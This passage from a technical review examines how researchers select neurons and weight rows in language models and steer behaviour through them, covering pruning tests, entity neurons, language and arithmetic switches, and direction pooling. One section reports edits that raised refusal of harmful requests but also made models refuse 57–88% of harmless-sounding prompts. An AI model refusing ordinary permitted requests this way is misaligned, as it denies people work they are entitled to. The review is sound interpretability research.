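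They then tried a much narrower target, Python comprehensions, which build a list in a single expression such as `[x ** 2 for x in numbers]`. They ranked neurons on 1,000 statements containing comprehensions, filtered out the general neurons, and zeroed ten per layer. The number of MBPP+ answers with a comprehension fell from 55 to 16, compared with 44 after zeroing neurons chosen for Python in general.

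*RACE* describes this as steering the model's style without breaking its code, but the evidence for that is weak. Most answers that still contained a comprehension were correct, but this measure excludes the answers that no longer had one. The paper prints five incorrect answers from the altered model. In two of the five, the original answer had used a comprehension and the altered model wrote a broken one. For example, it wrote `[num**2]` without the `for` clause that goes through the list. Part of the decline may therefore come from broken comprehensions rather than a shift to ordinary loops.

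### Removing the least and the most important rows

The tests described so far cover only the top of each ranking. Eswar and colleagues also tested the bottom, because someone who wants to shrink a model needs to know which parts they can safely remove.

The researchers zeroed rows of the model's weight matrices. Each row produces one output coordinate, so zeroing a row of the MLP's gate matrix silences a neuron, while zeroing a row of the down-projection removes one coordinate of the MLP's output. They ranked the rows from all layers together, about 1.4 million for Llama 3.1 8B, and then zeroed a fixed share from the bottom or the top. If a ranking is good, zeroing its bottom rows should do little damage and zeroing its top rows should do a lot. They scored the rows on training passages from Wikipedia and measured perplexity on separate test passages.

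The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose perplexity before the intervention was 10.6. Rank stability is the correlation between the ranking computed from eight passages and the one computed from 128, where 1 means an identical order.

| Selector | Rank stability | Perplexity without the least important 5% | Perplexity without the least important 30% | Perplexity without the most important 5% |
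|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 5,647 | 762,286 | 101 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 77,800 | 360,083 | 38,100 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.994 | 4,175 | 139,874 | 715,000 |
| AttnLRP | 0.913 | 71 | 830 | 611,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 13.3 | 98 | 653,000 |
| AttnLRP and integrated gradients combined | 0.945 | 12.6 | 66 | 3,260,000 |

Very high perplexities are hard to compare. A model that guessed evenly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would have a perplexity of about 128,000, so anything higher is worse than random guessing. When Eswar and colleagues removed the most important 30% of units, perplexity exceeded this level for every selector and for random choice. They summarise each selector by subtracting the perplexity after removing the lowest-ranked units from the perplexity after removing the highest-ranked ones, which at 30% mostly compares one broken model with another.

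The bottom of the rankings is more informative. The model could do without the rows that the effect-based selectors ranked lowest, but not those ranked lowest by activation size or Wanda. Removing the 30% of rows with the smallest activations made the model useless.

Removing the 5% of rows with the largest activations did about as much damage as removing the top 5% by AttnLRP or integrated gradients, and far more than removing 5% at random. So Eswar and colleagues' conclusion that mean activation is stable but fails causally is true at the bottom of its ranking but not at the top. The top matters more for choosing units to intervene on, though this removal test is rather blunt.

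Activation size also did well at finding the least important rows in one model, Gemma 3 12B. Removing the 10% of rows with the smallest activations left perplexity unchanged at 19, while removing the lowest 10% by AttnLRP raised it to 36 and by integrated gradients to 57. But removing 30% by activation size made the model collapse, while it still worked to some extent after removing 30% by either of the other two rankings.

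This test can be very noisy. A random 5% of rows should do similar damage whichever end of a random ranking it comes from, yet the two perplexities for Llama are 101 and 5,647. A few critical rows may account for this gap. We should therefore be cautious about gaps of ten or even fifty times between selectors, although the gap between 13 and 4,175 is harder to dismiss as noise.

Much of the success at the bottom of the rankings comes from choosing the right layers. Eswar and colleagues built a control that removed the same number of rows from each layer as AttnLRP but picked them at random. At 30% removal, the control's perplexity was 459, better than AttnLRP's 830. AttnLRP's large advantage over ordinary random choice therefore came from sparing the right layers, not the right rows. Integrated gradients easily beat random rows drawn from the same layers, with a perplexity of 98 against 1,301.

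Another control supports the same conclusion. Averaging AttnLRP's ranks with a shuffled version of the ranks from integrated gradients lowered perplexity from 830 to 119. Mixing in shuffled ranks should not improve a ranking that already orders its rows well. Averaging with the unshuffled ranks lowered perplexity further, to 66.

### Stable rankings and consistent units

A selector can rank units in a similar order on new data and still be unreliable, although researchers sometimes take that similarity as evidence of reliability. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, Wanda's ranking hardly changed between eight passages and 128, but the rows it ranked as dispensable were far from dispensable. The test of stability was also easy, since the 128 passages included the original eight.

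Ranking rows by the size of their weights is perfectly stable because it uses no data. But in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the 5% of rows with the smallest weights raised perplexity to about 92,000. Ranking by activation size is also stable because some rows produce much larger values than others on almost any text, so a few passages are enough to establish the order.

A less stable ranking can still be useful. Using eight passages instead of all 128 to compute integrated gradients somewhat changed which rows were ranked as dispensable, but removing 30% of the model gave a perplexity of 123, compared with 98 for the 128-passage ranking. Many rows must be about equally dispensable, so it doesn't matter much which of them are removed.

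None of this is evidence against choosing units that respond consistently, because rank stability doesn't measure how consistently each unit responds. Neuron J from the section on consistency is very inconsistent, responding to only one input in six. But on any large sample its mean will be about 2 and neuron K's about 1, so ranking by the mean will reliably place J above K. Conversely, two perfectly consistent neurons with means of 1.00 and 1.01 may swap places whenever a researcher collects new data. Eswar and colleagues did not test any selector that measures consistency.

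### Choosing rows that make a model refuse

Eswar and colleagues also tested whether selectors can find rows that affect one behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They looked for rows that push the model towards complying, since zeroing those should make it refuse.

The researchers took pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts and measured how strongly the model favoured words that begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", over words that begin a helpful answer, such as "Sure". They then used AttnLRP and integrated gradients to estimate each row's contribution to that preference. A row scored highly if it promoted compliance more on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones. They lowered the scores of rows that mattered for ordinary text, then zeroed the highest-scoring rows.

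In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the effect-based selectors raised the refusal rate for requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%, while the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. Selecting units by mean activation instead lowered the refusal rate for hateful requests from 49% to 12%.

The comparison was unfair to activation size, though, because the effect-based selectors used the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, while mean activation used only the size of the activations, which doesn't show which rows respond to harm. The difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts would have been a better test of whether activations can identify these rows.

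The test of AttnLRP's choice is stronger, because the researchers compared it with random rows in the same layers, averaging over three random choices.

| Type of request | Rows zeroed | Refusals with AttnLRP's rows | Refusals with random rows from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% |
| Adult content | 1% | 50% | 4% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% |
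| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% |

Choosing the right layers isn't enough here, unlike in the test of dispensable rows. However, the gap between the columns overstates the change from the original model. For hateful requests, the gap is 54 points, but AttnLRP's rows added only about 33 points to the original model's 49% refusal rate. The rest of the gap is there because random damage made the model refuse less often.

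The intervention also had large side effects. Refusals on a separate set of harmless prompts that sound harmful rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. For hate and crime, accuracy on school maths problems fell by 22 to 34 points. The medical and legal results came from models that had lost almost all ability to solve such problems, so calling this selective control of refusal would be misleading.

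The refusal rates warrant some caution for two further reasons. Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings and reported the best acceptable one, which tends to inflate the result. They also selected rows that affect the opening words of a refusal, then used a classifier that is sensitive to similar wording. However, the hate and crime edits also produced refusal rates of 76% to 98% on another benchmark with 45 categories of harm, which makes it less likely that the model had learned only a few opening phrases.

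Intervening on the rows chosen by either AttnLRP or integrated gradients made models refuse, but the two selectors chose very different rows. Of the rows in either selector's top 1%, only 3% to 6% were in both, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance. So a selector can pass a causal test with matched controls and still miss most of the rows that would work.

Neither selector was always better. Integrated gradients produced more refusals than the other method in nine of ten comparisons on the two smallest Llama models, but the two methods did better equally often on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B.

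### Emotion, style and language neurons

Smaller studies have compared scores based only on activations. Zhao and colleagues tested the four emotion-neuron scores described earlier on three models that accept speech. For each emotion, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that a score selected, then measured recognition of that emotion and the others. Measuring the other emotions provides a useful control because the same score selects the neurons for every emotion, so these sets are likely to be more alike than a selected set and a random one.

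Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in points, for the neurons' own emotion and then for the others.

| Ranking | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | −7.6 / −7.3 | 0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | 1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Distance from average frequency | −13.1 / 0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Gap to next highest frequency | −13.5 / 1.8 | −11.7 / 0.4 | −14.6 / 0.7 |

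Ranking by firing frequency selected neurons that Audio Flamingo 3 needed for every emotion, which would have looked like a success if the only comparison had been with random neurons. The two scores based on differences selected neurons with much more specific effects in all three models. Intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point at most. Zhao and colleagues did not match the random neurons by layer in the main experiment, but they report that matching made little difference in a pilot.

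The earlier explanation for entropy's poor results was that it favours neurons that rarely fire. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, removed such neurons before ranking the rest by entropy. The difference-based scores still worked better, this time for making models speak with a chosen emotion, so rare firing may not be the only reason entropy performs poorly.

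A neuron that separates two kinds of text very well may not help the model produce either. Enkhbayar zeroed 50 of the neurons in GPT-2 that best separated Melville's prose from GPT-4's imitation. The measured literary quality of GPT-2's writing rose by about a quarter, when it should have fallen if those neurons produced the style they respond to.

Entropy can also miss language neurons, because it counts only how often an activation is positive. A neuron whose value is around −0.25 on English and around −0.05 on every other language clearly distinguishes English, but by this definition it never fires. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing the full distributions of activations instead. For each pair of languages, the method measures how much the neuron's two distributions overlap, from 0 for separate to 1 for identical.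 It then splits the languages into two groups with as little overlap between them as possible, and assigns the neuron to the smaller group.

The researchers chose neurons using Wikipedia text in seven languages, then tested them on other texts. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, which is better here than setting it to zero because it removes only what distinguishes the target language. In Llama 3.1 8B, this damaged performance in the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron when the neurons were chosen by the new method as when they were chosen by entropy.

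Damage per neuron can favour a method that selects fewer neurons, because the last ones added to a longer list are usually weaker. Entropy had selected 4,587 neurons and the new method 2,972. The researchers therefore also compared the methods using equal numbers of neurons, and divided the damage to the target languages by the damage to the others. By this measure, the new method was still four to eight times as selective as entropy in Llama, but only 1.1 to 1.9 times as selective as an improved version of entropy that also rewards neurons for firing often. In a smaller model, SmolLM3-3B, it was 2.6 to 3.5 times as selective as the improved version.

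The largest gain was for English. Intervening on the neurons that both versions of entropy assigned to English had no measurable effect, while intervening on the new method's English neurons raised the model's average prediction error on English by 1.47 nats per token, more than quadrupling perplexity.

Chinese was the exception. The neurons that the new method assigned to Chinese alone raised the error by just 0.01, compared with 0.33 for those chosen by entropy. Most neurons that responded to Chinese also responded to another language, usually Japanese, and the method grouped these separately. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the error by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. Looking only for neurons specific to Chinese would therefore wrongly suggest that Llama has hardly any neurons that matter for the language.

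## Control through a single unit

Most of the interventions in the previous section changed at least a few units in every layer, and often thousands in total, but some behaviours respond strongly to a single unit. In the best-known early example, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and fixing that unit's value largely determined which kind of review the network generated. The network was trained on little except reviews, where sentiment matters almost everywhere. Several studies from 2026 look for similar control in general-purpose transformers.

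### Suppressing and injecting entity cells

The strongest case so far comes from Yona and colleagues, who used their consistency score to pick one candidate neuron for each of 200 well-known entities. They tested the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B in two ways.

First, they suppressed each neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. When the factor for Barack Obama's neuron reached −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a check that required a substantial loss of recall for the matching entity without breaking the model.

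Yona and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary for recall. But a factor of −3 reverses and triples a neuron's contribution rather than just removing it. This could push the model away from Obama even if other neurons could identify him. Recall at a factor of zero would be a better measure of necessity.

In the second test, the researchers checked whether one neuron could supply an entity that the prompt didn't name. They replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at X to their average over many entities. They then changed only the selected neuron, moving its activation towards or past its value when the prompt contains the real name. They counted a success when the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most likely next tokens, and used only the 109 questions on which the model met this criterion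 when given the name.

| Activations at the placeholder | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity plus the matching neuron | 63.3% |
| Average entity plus another entity's neuron | 1.8% |

Using the top five neurons instead of one hardly helped, raising the number of entities that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79.

The neuron supplies what distinguishes Obama from the average, since the average state alone almost never gives the right answer. It doesn't build a representation of Obama by itself, because the average state already gives later layers the information that X is some person, place or other entity.

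The success rate is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. Choosing the best of nine can't account for most of the effect, because nine independent attempts with a 1.8% chance each would succeed at least once only about 15% of the time.

The published list of neurons gives mixed evidence on whether they represent entities or words. Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded the activations at that word. However, Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, so the last word doesn't always determine the neuron.

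The findings carried over well to the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, where 190 of the 200 entities kept the same neuron and 123 neurons passed the suppression check. Results were weaker in Qwen3-8B, where 42 entities remained after a similar check that also required the model to know an answer. They were much worse in the four models from other families.

| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Also passed injection with up to five neurons |
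|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall of the comparison entity. Single-neuron control of facts therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, and the selection method may suit Qwen2.5 best.

### How far a dose turns the residual stream

The strengths in the injection test ranged from 1 to 200, which raises the question of how large a change to one neuron really is. Let r be the residual stream at some token and v the neuron's write vector. Adding t to the neuron's activation changes the stream to r + tv. In a space with thousands of dimensions, v is usually almost at right angles to r, so by Pythagoras the new stream has length

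‖r + tv‖ = √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²)

Let g be the length of the added write divided by the length of the original stream, g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖. The cosine of the angle between the new stream and v is the part of the new stream that lies along v, divided by its whole length:

cos θ = t‖v‖ / √(‖r‖² + t²‖v‖²) = g / √(1 + g²)

A cosine of 0 means the stream is still perpendicular to the write vector, and a cosine near 1 means the two point in almost the same direction.

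| Dose, g | Alignment with the write vector | Rotation of the stream | Alignment with the original stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.447 | 27° | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 45° | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 63° | 0.447 |

The angle matters because each later layer rescales the stream to a standard length before reading it. After a very large dose, the rescaled stream therefore contains little besides the neuron's own write. The extra length also matters because later layers add their outputs to the unscaled stream. At g = 2, the stream is 2.2 times as long as before, so the same later output changes its direction less.

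Raw activation changes are also hard to compare across neurons because g depends on the length of each neuron's write vector. Suppose the stream has length 10 and two neurons have write vectors of length 0.5 and 2. Adding 10 to each activation gives g = 0.5 for the first neuron and g = 2 for the second. This fourfold difference could mislead a researcher into concluding that the first neuron controls a behaviour and the second only breaks the model.

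### The window between the trigger and collapse

In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) uses this alignment to study when one neuron can control a behaviour. The trigger is the alignment at which the behaviour switches, and the collapse point is the alignment at which the output degenerates into repetition or scrambled text. Coherent control is possible only if the trigger is reached before the collapse point, and Liu calls the range between them the control window.

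Liu acknowledges that this is close to a definition. The substantial claim is that researchers can estimate the collapse point before intervening. The average dose at collapse for random neurons was between 1.37 and 1.79 times the length of the residual stream in seven models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, but only 0.31 times in Gemma-3-4B.

Gemma is probably so fragile because almost all the length of its residual stream lies in one coordinate. If a stream has a value of 100 in one coordinate and a combined length of 10 in all the others, a write of length 31 is less than a third of the stream's total length but about three times the length of everything outside that coordinate.

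The window is clearest for two simple behaviours. One neuron in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B makes the model answer in Chinese instead of English. Another, in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, makes the model multiply when prompted to add, as does one in Qwen3.5-2B. The doses in the table come from solving the formula above for g.

| Behaviour | Model | Alignment at trigger | Dose at trigger | Alignment at collapse | Dose at collapse |
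|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | Qwen3-4B | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| Addition to multiplication | Qwen3.5-2B | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 1.55 |
| Addition to multiplication | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3–0.4 | 0.31–0.44 | 0.84 | 1.55 |

These windows are wide, but even the smallest effective dose is about a third of the whole residual stream, far more than one neuron normally adds to it.

The controls for the language neuron and Llama's arithmetic neuron are fairly convincing. For each, Liu tested ten random neurons from the same layer that needed a similar change in activation to reach a given dose. None of the 20 produced the switch, and the model kept writing fluent English or adding correctly. The language neuron still produced the switch when the prompt told the model to answer only in English, as did the arithmetic neuron when the prompt included worked examples of addition.

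Whether an intervention appears to trigger a behavior depends on how many tokens the researcher lets the model generate. Within its window, the language neuron changed the first generated token, but at an alignment of only 0.20, Chinese took 96 tokens to appear in half the answers. The arithmetic neuron in Llama never produced the product before the eighth token at any dose, so a test of the next token alone would have missed the effect.

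Liu also predicted the windows of 15 new neurons. The predicted alignment at collapse was off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 outside the final layers. Predictions of whether a window existed were right for 11 of the 15 neurons, but always predicting a window would have been right for 10. The theory is therefore much better at estimating collapse than at finding neurons that control something. Some models also had windows for refusal, usually narrower than those for language and arithmetic.

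Some behaviours have no window. Liu expects control only over a choice between distinct modes, such as English and Chinese, and found no single neuron that switched the output format to JSON. The model or the layer can also rule out a window. Gemma's output collapses at an alignment of about 0.3, which is around where language and arithmetic switch in other models. Gemma also normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which kept the neurons tested there below an alignment of 0.19 however high their activations went. In the last layers of the Qwen models, some neurons had no effect at any coherent dose, probably because too few layers remained to act on their output.

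### Why a large gradient can mislead

Liu argues that a large gradient often indicates a neuron that will break the model when steered. The gradient with respect to a neuron's activation is the slope of the output along the direction of the neuron's write vector, multiplied by the vector's length. Doubling the length doubles the gradient, but half the increase in activation is then enough to make the model collapse. Ranking by gradient therefore favours neurons that collapse the output soonest when every neuron receives the same raw increase.

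Stating the dose relative to the residual stream removes this problem, because the length of the write vector then cancels out. But a neuron's gradient can still be close to zero if its write direction barely affects the output at small doses, even when later layers turn a large enough dose into a different behaviour. In a pool of 61 neurons, Llama's arithmetic neuron had the lowest gradient score. The language neuron was in the bottom few percent of its ranking, yet it switched the language on all 12 prompts tested.

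This can be consistent with the nearly linear effects that Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga measured, because they chose most of their neurons at random and tested one-token factual answers. A few neurons could behave very differently from the rest, especially at large doses and over longer answers. Liu limits the claim to simple next-token gradients. Neurons found using gradients do sometimes have strong control, as the next study shows, so discarding every neuron with a large gradient would be a mistake.

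Liu also tried ranking neurons by how sharply the output's response curves, which put the arithmetic neuron first in the pool of 61. But when he ranked 200 neurons in a Qwen model this way, the top-ranked neurons had no effect on their own. He prefers to shortlist neurons whose activations differ between two kinds of prompt, then test each one over a range of doses.

### A preference for the number 17

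When someone asks for a number between 1 and 30, every whole number in the range is a valid answer, but Qwen3-4B strongly favours 17. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, looked for a neuron that affects this preference. An intervention that changes only the preference should still produce a number in the range, which makes it easy to distinguish from one that damages the model.

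The layer 29 neuron they selected has its clearest effect when the range is 1 to 40, where the model rarely chooses 17. They zeroed it on new wordings of the request, sampled 32 replies for each, and repeated the test with selected neurons in two related models.

| Model | Replies of 17 before | Replies of 17 after zeroing | 95% interval for the increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 77% | 56 to 92 |
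| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0% | 69% | 47 to 88 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15% | 95% | 66 to 92 |

Zeroing 100 random neurons with write vectors of similar length raised the probability of 17 by at most 0.003. However, the researchers did not match these neurons on activation size, and the selected neuron's activation can be large (about −9.9 on one prompt).

A later test in Qwen3-4B used a control neuron whose added write was the same size as the selected neuron's. Across 18 prompts, fixed doses to the selected neuron shifted the balance between the numbers 17 and 23 in the predicted direction in 34 of 36 cases. In the other two, the shift was too small to count. The average effect was about ten times that of the control. This is better evidence that the direction of the neuron's write matters as well as its size, though it rests on one control neuron.

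The same search found no suitable single neuron in Qwen3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In the models where the search succeeded, arithmetic, copying and comparison checks stayed correct, but none of these models met all the validation criteria the researchers had set in advance.

Two rankings supplied candidate neurons for a zeroing test. One ranking estimated how much each neuron's change in activation would favour one first digit over another when the allowed range changed. The original version averaged the size of this estimate over prompts, ignoring its sign. The corrected version averages the signed estimates and then takes the size of the result, so estimates with opposite signs cancel out. This favours neurons that push the same way on every prompt, which is useful for reliable control. The correction moved the selected neuron down to 31st place, outside the 20 that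 this ranking contributed. The neuron stayed in the search because it came first in the other ranking, which used gradients and still averaged sizes. It then came first in the zeroing test, but exploratory tests had already drawn attention to it. Huang and Liu did not repeat the corrected search for the other two models.

Zeroing the neuron has a strong effect, but this doesn't mean that the neuron explains why the model's choices normally vary. To test this, Huang and Liu recorded its activation when the prompt asked for a uniformly random choice and copied that value into a run with an ordinary request. On a scale where 1 means that the output matches the other prompt's distribution, the output moved by an average of between 0.001 and 0.017 in each of the three models. In a similar test with prompts that asked for a random number, replacing the whole residual stream at layer 29 moved the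 output by 0.42 in Qwen3-4B and 0.35 in Qwen3-8B, while replacing only the neuron moved it slightly in the wrong direction. As in Yavuz's capital-city experiment, changing a neuron can strongly affect the answer even if the neuron carries little of the information that normally changes it.

The study also shows that the same push can change one answer but not another. On one prompt, Qwen3-4B was almost undecided between 17 and 15, and raising the neuron's activation by 1.8 just before the model answered changed its answer from 17 to 15. The first digit stayed the same, and the intervention ended before the model chose the second. Its effect carried over through the cached attention keys and values, which the model reuses for later tokens. Swapping only the cached keys and values of layers 32 and 33 produced about 68% of the full shift in the odds between 7 and 5.

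| Prompt | Log-odds of 7 over 5 before | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected prompt | 0.39 | −0.42 | 17 becomes 15 |
| New wording, 5% higher dose | 10.93 | −0.36 | 17 stays 17 |

The neuron had a similar effect on both prompts, but only the first was close enough to a tie for the answer to change. If we count only changed answers, we mix up the strength of the intervention with how close the prompt already was to a tie.

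### Making a character more distant

In language and arithmetic, the alternatives are clear, but researchers often want to control something vaguer, such as tone. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) tried to make Qwen3.5-4B play a "distant crush", a texting partner who is guarded and only sometimes warm.

They wrote a guarded and an eager reply to each of eight messages. For each neuron, they took the difference in mean activation between the two sets of replies and multiplied it by the length of the neuron's write vector divided by the typical length of the residual stream. After behavioural tests, they chose neuron 7515 in layer 9. They added to its activation at every token, with the dose defined like g above.

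Three language models rated each reply from 1 to 5 for how distant it was. They were not told which intervention had produced the reply. Each average covers 27 replies, and the row for random neurons gives the range of three such averages.

| Intervention | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Random neurons from layer 9, dose 0.3 | 1.50–1.83 | 1.29–2.00 | 1.17–1.71 |
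| Neuron 7515, dose 0.3 | 2.92 | 2.96 | 2.58 |
| Neuron 7515, dose 0.4 | 3.21 | 3.29 | 3.08 |

The three random neurons also made the character somewhat more distant, so a comparison with the unaltered model alone would have overstated the effect. The selected neuron still had a considerably larger effect than any of them. When Chawla and Dhiman switched the sign of the dose between messages, the replies moved in the planned direction in 18 to 21 of 24 cases, depending on the rater, compared with 7 to 9 for a random neuron. A human reviewer who compared replies blind judged many pairs about the same, but when they noticed a difference, they also found the selected neuron's replies more distant.

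At a dose of 0.5, which is an alignment of only 0.45, the replies became vaguer instead of colder and less coherent. Liu found collapse for language and arithmetic at a much higher alignment, 0.84. The methods differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the gap is that Liu detected collapse mainly through repeated text. A reply can become incoherent long before it repeats itself, so the usable window may be much narrower than the measured one.

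Lower doses also impaired the character's answers. The unaltered character correctly answered "what is 9 times 6" in all three trials, and the random-neuron versions did so in eight of nine. With neuron 7515 at 0.3, the character was right in one of three trials and otherwise avoided the question, sometimes by saying "Who cares about math". Without the character prompt, ratings of how well the model completed ordinary tasks fell only from 4.06 to 3.97.

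Chawla and Dhiman first tried four neurons from a public catalogue, but none produced the intended style. One, labelled "Partner", mostly inserted the word "partner". They also cite replications which found that many published single-neuron recipes are fragile or have unspecific effects. Their own neuron passed stricter tests, but they chose it and its dose through exploratory trials. They also didn't compare it with simply telling the model to be guarded, so we can't tell whether steering is a useful way to get this behaviour.

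### When one neuron serves several concepts

The usual objection to single-neuron control is that many neurons are polysemantic. If a neuron responds to both sport and finance, zeroing it to suppress the model's handling of sport may also damage its handling of finance.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) proposes intervening on a neuron only when its activation is in the range typical of the target concept. Its method, NeuronLens, computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the neuron's activation on inputs with that concept. It sets activations between μ − 2.5σ and μ + 2.5σ to zero and leaves others unchanged. If the activations for the concept are normally distributed, this range covers almost 99% of them.

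Suppose a neuron averages 4 on sport and 0 on finance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. The range for sport is then 2.75 to 5.25. Values for finance almost never fall in that range, so the method can remove the neuron's contribution to sport with almost no effect on finance. But if the averages are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the range is −1.5 to 3.5 and includes about 93% of the values for finance. The method then disrupts finance almost as much as always zeroing the neuron would.

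Haider and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in GPT-2. They tested the method on text classification by trying to make a model fail on one class while preserving its performance on the others. Their units are coordinates of the residual stream near the end of the model. They intervened on 50% of these units in GPT-2 and 30% in Llama-3.2-3B, so the experiments test the range rule on large sets and do not test control through one neuron.

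| Model and task | Target class, always zeroing | Other classes, always zeroing | Target class, range only | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, news topics | −87 | −16 | −85 | −6 |
| GPT-2, emotions | −74 | −10 | −74 | −4 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia topics | −81 | −15 | −78 | −2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, news topics | −93 | −66 | −94 | −48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, emotions | −80 | −70 | −80 | −59 |
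| Llama-3.2-3B, encyclopedia topics | −99 | −91 | −99 | −66 |

The figures are changes in accuracy, in points. In every row, the range rule lowered accuracy on the target class by nearly the same amount and on the other classes by less. The side effects became fairly small in GPT-2, but in Llama the other classes still lost between 48 and 66 points, so the control was far from selective.

Accuracy also understates the damage. On news topics in GPT-2, the model's average probability for the correct answer on the other classes fell by 22 points with the range rule, compared with 16 when the researchers always zeroed the coordinates. For one of the four topics, it fell by 51 points with the range rule and 4 with zeroing.

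The range rule is also less useful for steering than for removal. It acts only when the neuron's activation is already in the range typical of the concept, so it can't introduce a behaviour that the input doesn't elicit. Turning an English answer into Chinese requires setting the neuron to a value it wouldn't otherwise take, and a range measured on ordinary inputs can't show what else that will change.

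## Control through sets of units and through directions

Steering a model through one neuron usually requires a large change in that neuron's activation, and the neuron often has other functions too. If the change is spread over many units, no unit has to change much or respond to only one thing. Researchers either choose a set of units and change each by its own amount, or add one vector to the residual stream, which has the same effect as changing many units together.

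### Why pooling weak signals helps

Suppose each of n units distinguishes harmful from harmless questions, but only weakly. Each unit's average differs between the two kinds of question by d standard deviations. We can set the standard deviation to 1, so d is also the difference in averages. If we average the n units, the difference is still d, but the variation shrinks. When the noise in every pair of units has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

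(n + n(n − 1)ρ) / n² = (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The n comes from the units' own variances, and the n(n − 1)ρ comes from the pairs. Dividing d by the square root of this variance gives the separation of the pooled signal:

separation = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

The table shows the result for d = 0.5.

| Units | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.58 | 1.31 | 0.94 |
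| 100 | 5.00 | 2.05 | 1.10 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 2.22 | 1.12 |
| Ceiling | None | 2.24 | 1.12 |

If the responses are normally distributed, a single unit with d = 0.5 has a higher value for the harmful question in 64% of pairs. The average of 100 units is higher for the harmful question in 93% of pairs when ρ is 0.05, and in more than 99.9% when the noise is independent.

Averaging removes only the noise that the units don't share. As n grows, the separation approaches d/√ρ, so even with a correlation of 0.05, most units beyond the first hundred add little. Unequal weights can sometimes exceed this limit. Suppose two units share much of their noise, but harmful questions raise one by d and lower the other by d. Their average carries no signal, but subtracting one from the other cancels the shared noise and gives a separation of d√(2/(1 − ρ)), or 2d when ρ is 0.5. This is one reason to look for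 a direction, which has a separate weight for each unit, instead of taking a plain average.

Neuroscientists make the same calculation for population codes, in which many broadly tuned brain cells jointly represent something that no single cell represents precisely. Cells in the motor cortex, for instance, each respond to a wide range of arm movements, but their combined activity indicates the direction of a movement quite accurately. The comparison is limited because a brain cell's response varies even when the stimulus is the same. An ordinary language model computes essentially the same activations every time it reads the same text, so its "noise" is variation between different texts of the same kind.

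### A steadier reading is not steadier control

The formula describes what an observer can read from the units. Control also requires later layers to use the direction the units write to. The first section's neuron D fired only on questions about France but raised "Paris" and "Rome" equally. A hundred copies of D, each with independent noise, would indicate the topic very reliably, but steering all of them would leave the margin between the two answers unchanged.

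A different calculation suggests why pooling might help with control. Suppose raising a neuron by one unit adds a push of 0.1 in a useful direction shared by all the neurons and a push of 1 in an irrelevant direction, and the irrelevant directions are unrelated to each other. With one neuron, the irrelevant push is ten times as large as the useful one. If we raise 100 neurons by one unit each, the useful pushes add up to 10, but the irrelevant ones partly cancel and combine to a length of only about √100 = 10, so the two are about equal.

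As with the noise, this works only for side effects that the neurons don't share. If all 100 neurons also make the text more formal, that effect grows as fast as the intended one.

### Adding and removing a direction

The simplest way to find a direction is to take the difference of means, which an earlier section used to rank individual neurons. Here the researcher applies it to the whole residual stream at one layer:

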